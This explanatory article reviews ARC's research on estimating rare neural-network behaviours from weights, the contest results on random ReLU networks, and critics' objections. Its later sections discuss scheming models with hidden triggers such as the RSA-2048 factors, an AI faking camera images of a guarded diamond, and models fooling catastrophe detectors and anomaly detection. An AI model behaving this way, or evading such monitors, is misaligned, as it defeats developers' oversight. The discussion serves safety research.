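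Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, the candidate method from the 2022 paper, without running the network on any input. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all 0. The algorithm extends covariance propagation, which tracks only the first two orders, to any chosen maximum order K.

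Matrix multiplications change cumulants by a simple exact rule. For ReLU, the algorithm uses a series of polynomials and drops the later terms. This is safe for two different neurons in a network of large width n, because their covariance is typically about 1/√n and its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the error from dropping those terms does not shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore handle the terms in which a neuron appears more than once separately. With these corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width grows, but it stopped falling when they removed the corrections.

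They also found a compact way to store the higher cumulants. A layer's third-order cumulants form a table of n³ numbers, but the algorithm can store them in about n². One run of the network takes time proportional to n², so sampling takes about n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The compact algorithm takes about n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, where the required squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller. It leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be before the algorithm is faster than sampling.

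Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same accuracy. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

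For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. The algorithm used about as many operations as drawing 5,695 samples would, and sampling with that many is worse than guessing 0 for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around two in a million. It outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

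This is a more direct success for ARC's approach than the 2024 experiment, because the estimate comes from the weights alone. But the rare event is just an unusually large value in a random network with no hidden trigger.

The savings are in the number of operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

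Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted the smaller network's weights to lower the estimated average error. The training worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of compute. They suggest this is because the algorithm is only reliable on random networks, and a network stops being random as it trains.

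### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants get the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activations in the last layer within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling.

Sampling did best in the first phase, which used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the leading methods were mostly variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), describes one team that entered both a sampling estimator and a mechanistic one. On a set of 30 networks, the mechanistic entry's error was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times that of sampling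 with carefully spaced inputs.

For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance, and the standings changed completely. In September, 504aldo, a solo contestant in about tenth place, published a method that tracks third-order cumulants and approximates the fourth-order ones. *Everything we tried* reports a mean squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ using a quarter of the compute budget, against 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ for ARC's covariance propagation. 504aldo estimates that pure sampling scored about 200 times worse after adjusting for compute. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code. 504aldo did not know how the leaders achieved lower errors with less compute.

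These were public standings, and the final ranking depends on new networks. 504aldo's method contains constants fitted to example networks, so it isn't derived entirely from the weights. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover the separate prize for ideas, treat fine-tuned constants and heavy sampling as less interesting.

The reversal fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. It was also 1/64 in the four-layer networks of the May paper. Cumulant methods do well when a network is wide relative to its depth. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

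### Networks that have learned something

Neither the May paper nor the contest covers trained networks, the ones that could be dangerous. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would update the estimate during training, is still missing. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that stops at order three or four would leave them out. ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice" on which ones to track, updated at every training step.

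In its description of the contest, AIcrowd calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard". ARC's furthest published progress on it is for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights. ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for these networks. At the end of 2025, it had a way to record the information an estimator would need but was still looking for an efficient way to turn that information into an estimate. ARC has also released AlgZoo, a collection of very small models, to test mechanistic estimation on networks of increasing complexity.

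Language models' inputs are a further difficulty because they are text that people have written, and there is no formula for their distribution. The May algorithm starts from a Gaussian, whose cumulants are known exactly. Wu and colleagues list both the inputs and trained weights as open problems.

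## The sceptics' objections and ARC's replies

Trained weights and real text are not the only gaps in ARC's plan. In May 2026 Mike Winer, who wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, listed what the plan needs and how far ARC had got with each part:

- **Estimators that work from the weights.** This is the most advanced part. Winer hopes outside academics will extend the work on MLPs to transformers and other kinds of computation.
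- **A way to detect structure as training adds it, and to pass it to the estimator as advice.** Winer calls many of the ideas here half-baked, since ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. Continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
- **A treatment of real-world data.** ARC has spent very little time on this, but Winer thinks it has recently become a series of bounded technical questions.
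- **A specification of good behaviour**, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores what the model does. Winer considers this the most neglected part, and ARC will not be able to test techniques for it for years.
- **Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional)**, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Winer cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

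Nearly all of ARC's experimental results concern the first item. The critics mostly write about the others.

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In 2025 he published three posts about its plans, which ARC recommends on its website. Matolcsi gave the full plan about a 0 per cent chance of success, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He thought the work might still produce a useful technique along the way. ARC has since changed some of the ideas he objected to, so the most important replies are Christiano's from 2026.

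### Ten random words

In *Low Probability Estimation*, which shares its title with Hilton's talk, Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from an English dictionary, to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and Matolcsi does not see how anyone could estimate their total probability. He thinks an estimator must eventually handle such questions to be useful.

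A commenter on ARC's 2024 essay explained how such estimates could be too low or too high. If a single cause makes several of a model's checks pass together, presuming independence understates the risk, and the error grows exponentially with the number of checks. If a model will invent fake weapon instructions for a novel but never gives real ones, an estimator that cannot tell the two apart will overstate the risk. An ARC researcher replied and agreed that things were not very likely to work out entirely as hoped.

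ARC usually answers that its estimates do not have to be accurate in absolute terms, but only have to reflect the probabilities "as well as the model does". Matolcsi spent a year trying to find out what this meant. On one reading, the estimator should capture whatever the training process "knows", but he could not say what that would be for a 100-word reply that ends in a threat. On another reading, a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely it is to see its signal to attack, and ARC wants to extract that number. Matolcsi thinks this just restates the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The number would appear in the model's reasoning on one particular occasion, so he does not see how passing distributions through the network would help.

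ARC has since adopted a clearer standard, the matching sampling principle. In Christiano's 2026 version, a single explanation of the network should help with typical questions about it, though a very specific question may need extra advice. The estimates should also improve with more computation.

That standard can be tested, which answers much of the complaint about vagueness. But it doesn't make the ten-word question any easier, because an estimator can match sampling on a very rare threat by answering 0. Nobody has shown that ARC's estimators can do better than that on a trained language model.

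### Untrue, unnecessary and unkind

In Matolcsi's example, an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. Each property appears in only 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about 8 prompts in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the three never coincide in the 10,000 sampled prompts, the sample can't show whether they coincide in 8 prompts in a trillion or in one in 100,000, a rate more than a million times higher.

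The correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts, so analysing the weights will not reveal it unless the model has learned it. ARC held that it did not need to know anything the model had not learned. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it rules out many everyday uses, because a model usually has not learned how often users will provoke it into misbehaving. The standard therefore suits deliberate catastrophes better than accidents, because a model cannot plan around a correlation it has not learned but can still fail by accident because of it.

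This is one case of what ARC calls empirical regularities, patterns that have to be observed because they cannot be deduced from the model. Matolcsi's simplest example is that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". An analysis of a language model could explain why only if it included the history of American politics, so it has to take the pattern as given. But if ARC also took it as given that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, a deceptive model would pass.

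In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid drawing a strict line by giving its search for explanations a limited budget and a measure of which facts mattered most. Matolcsi saw no way to define that measure. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that contains hidden deception.

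An ARC researcher first replied in the comments that a good theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be valuable even without the full plan. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, since any model capable enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. The researcher still preferred to work out explanations first, because that would make the problem of regularities easier to state.

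In his 2026 reply, Christiano goes further and says ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. ARC used to expect that it would have to accept some facts about pure computation without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now, given two chess programs, for example, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers one program's chance of winning. Its answer should be more accurate than one obtained by playing out games with the same amount of compute. Empirical regularities would remain unexplained only in data from an unknown source.

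ARC would learn the simplest facts that account for such data, then derive the model's behaviour from those facts and the weights. A method that prefers simple facts could learn that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it should not adopt "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Winer says ARC is willing to learn from samples of the world but not from samples of the model's behaviour because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nobody has optimised the world that way, unless someone has poisoned the data.

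In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. ARC would use the samples to estimate that average, then calculate the network's expected output from its weights. This is more accurate than running the same samples through the network and averaging the results.

The reply makes clear where the line should fall. It also means that if ARC fails to explain a network in a purely computational setting, it cannot blame empirical regularities. But ARC has not tried the method on real text, and Christiano says it is not the main focus. ARC also still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes those needed to predict the model's training loss, which he argues should include anything the model could have learned.

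Models that search the web or hire people raise a related difficulty, because their success depends on things outside the network. We often explain what people do by their goals. For example, the shop will have food tomorrow because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Matolcsi points out that this kind of explanation is dangerous when applied to an AI guarding a diamond, because "It is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the pictures equally well if the AI has stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the job. Christiano agrees that aligning one system would not guarantee the alignment of the systems it builds, and says ARC's plan offers no such guarantee.

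### Lost in the noise

Matolcsi's objection about triggers applies even to a perfect estimator. Suppose a model plans to cause a catastrophe only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Testers who do not know the factors can include them only by chance, and a random 1,024-bit number has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. The estimated probability of catastrophe would be correct but so small that training against it would be "lost in the noise" and probably leave the model's plan unchanged.

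Less extreme triggers also require a suitable distribution, and Matolcsi thinks adversaries would struggle to construct one. Every sample would have to be realistic, and the adversary would have to guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in the distribution without being able to say where. In a 2024 essay, ARC suggests two rough ways to construct a distribution. One is to add noise to the training inputs. Taken to the limit, this gives a distribution that includes every possible input, but most of the catastrophic ones would be nothing like the inputs the model receives in use. The other is to have AI systems alter training inputs or write new ones, and then estimate how often that process would produce a catastrophe. ARC accepts that neither would catch every deceptive model.

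*Where did D go?*, a critique of ARC's newer work on estimators, points out that all the results in that work assume an input distribution fixed in advance. Such an assumption is normal in a mathematical theorem, but a system that knows more about its future surroundings than its testers do could exploit it.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he wants to train models on a measure that covers situations developers cannot sample in the lab. An explanation of why a model performs well should show which assumptions its performance depends on, and developers could then ask what happens when those assumptions fail. For the RSA-2048 model, this might mean estimating the chance of catastrophe given that the factors appear, without multiplying by the tiny chance of guessing them. That would be a good answer if ARC could do it, but the objection stands for now because there is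 no method for finding such conditions in a trained network.

### A detector that the model can fool

A good estimate is only as useful as the catastrophe detector, C, on which it depends. In its 2024 essay, ARC proposes building C from a weaker AI system that developers trust. The system would have more time than the model it checks, and it could question the model, run experiments and flag anything it did not understand. A much smarter model might still fool the system. Matolcsi adds that a system developers trust for short tasks may not stay trustworthy when many copies of it deliberate for a long time.

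A commenter on the essay argued that if a weaker model can check an action with little compute, developers can have it check every output, which would cover most of the cases that worry ARC. ARC replied that monitoring does not produce a model that is unlikely to attempt a catastrophe. In an emergency there may also be no safe action to fall back on, so blocking the model's output could be disastrous. These are good reasons to want more than a monitor, but they do not make the catastrophe detector, C, harder to fool. ARC thinks a one-in-a-million chance of catching any given catastrophe might be enough. It has put little work into C because it considers the estimator more likely to fail.

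Christiano more recently suggested using the estimator to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over. But a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Developers could instead estimate the probability for a hypothetical investigation that starts after they shut down every AI system. Christiano thinks such estimates would get ARC most of what it wants but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

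### Good for the wrong reason

The 2024 essay proposed strengthening C by applying mechanistic anomaly detection to actions that look harmless. In 2025 ARC also saw anomaly detection as a possible answer to the RSA-2048 trigger, since it would check each input as it arrived, without needing a distribution that already included the trigger.

Matolcsi describes the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Developers take a large set of trusted examples and explain why an AI's actions in them lead to the cameras showing a diamond in its vault. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new case. The explanation should not account for a case in which the AI has stolen the diamond and faked the pictures.

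Harmless events can also be new, so they could set off false alarms. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which the AI defeats with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that appears nowhere in the examples. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off a false alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases, but agreed that the plan had to deal with them.

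ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The test fails when a robber tampers with the cameras. An honest AI that protects both cameras would appear to be tampering, because removing half of its actions would leave one camera exposed to the robber, and the cameras could then disagree. ARC had no solution to this when Matolcsi wrote.

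A schemer poses the opposite problem. It behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and it later betrays its developers for what is, in a sense, the same reason. A detector using a broad definition of the model's "usual reason" would miss the betrayal, while a narrow definition would cause constant false alarms.

ARC also studied a simpler version, in which a slow trusted model T defines the right answer and the task is to detect, without running T, when a faster model U's answer differs. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. If T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U is a neural network, they may often choose the same move even though nothing in U's activations corresponds to a part of T's search.

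The 2026 changes do little for anomaly detection. Winer says that nobody has turned the hope for it into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. Calling it optional seems to understate its importance, since much of the older plan for C and for rare triggers depended on it.

### Christiano's two bets

A more basic question is whether ARC can find explanations at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides this question into two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be correct, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, for example, people can eventually work out why. He thinks the same is true of a large language model's success at maths problems, although nobody can yet predict its success rate from its weights.

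Matolcsi is less sure, and cites the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore committed to the conjecture either being false or having a simple explanation that everyone has missed. This one example shows that ARC's confidence goes beyond the cases it has checked, though it does not refute the first bet.

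The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, a search like the one that trains a network could also find its explanation. Christiano puts this at "less than 50-50". An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, had already called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk. At the time, ARC expected significant progress within six months on two other challenges, one of which was checking whether a behaviour happens "because of" a given explanation. This check is the core of anomaly detection, the part that Winer still could not describe in 2026.

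ARC's plan to build the explanation during training has some support from cryptography, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. But Matolcsi asks what happens if a company only adapts a base model it made years earlier. ARC would have missed the part of training it needed to watch, and might have to ask the company to start again.

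Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, and to answer questions that sampling cannot. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He thinks few other projects offer as much. If the technical bet is wrong, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

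One objection is that ARC could wait until existing methods fail and then let better AI systems do the research. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic, with people busy responding to immediate threats and AI systems still producing conceptual work that is hard to trust. He also thinks the gap between today's systems and superhuman ones is small enough that researchers can do much of the thinking now.

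There may not be much time. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. In an interview that Patel introduces in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

Christiano also gives one of the main arguments against his own choice, which is that developers are far from the limits of existing methods and could reduce the risk considerably by pushing them harder. One commenter disagreed, arguing that no alignment technique now in use has a real chance of scaling to superintelligence. If that is right, a backup plan is worth more, but ARC is no more likely to succeed.

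### Can alignment be read from a computation?

Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough. On this view, alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and the results. For example, following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. The weights determine what the model computes, but not which differences in that computation matter to people.

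Christiano's replies elsewhere in the thread answer part of this. ARC's estimator would never report that a chess program "is not trying". If people asked how likely the program was to win, the estimator would give a lower probability in games where the program had decided to play badly. People would supply the question, and the explanation would only help to answer it. The commenter's objection is therefore weak for questions with precise definitions, such as who wins a game or whether C returns 1.

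The objection has more force when nobody can define what they want. Christiano plans to move from computations to things people can observe, and then to hidden facts such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. He would define such a fact as whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations, but says this is "far from a complete story". Winer hopes that an AI could help users according to their current preferences and leave hard questions to their future selves. The AI would need a reason to improve the world and not just the user's opinion of it, and ARC has barely begun working on how to train for that.
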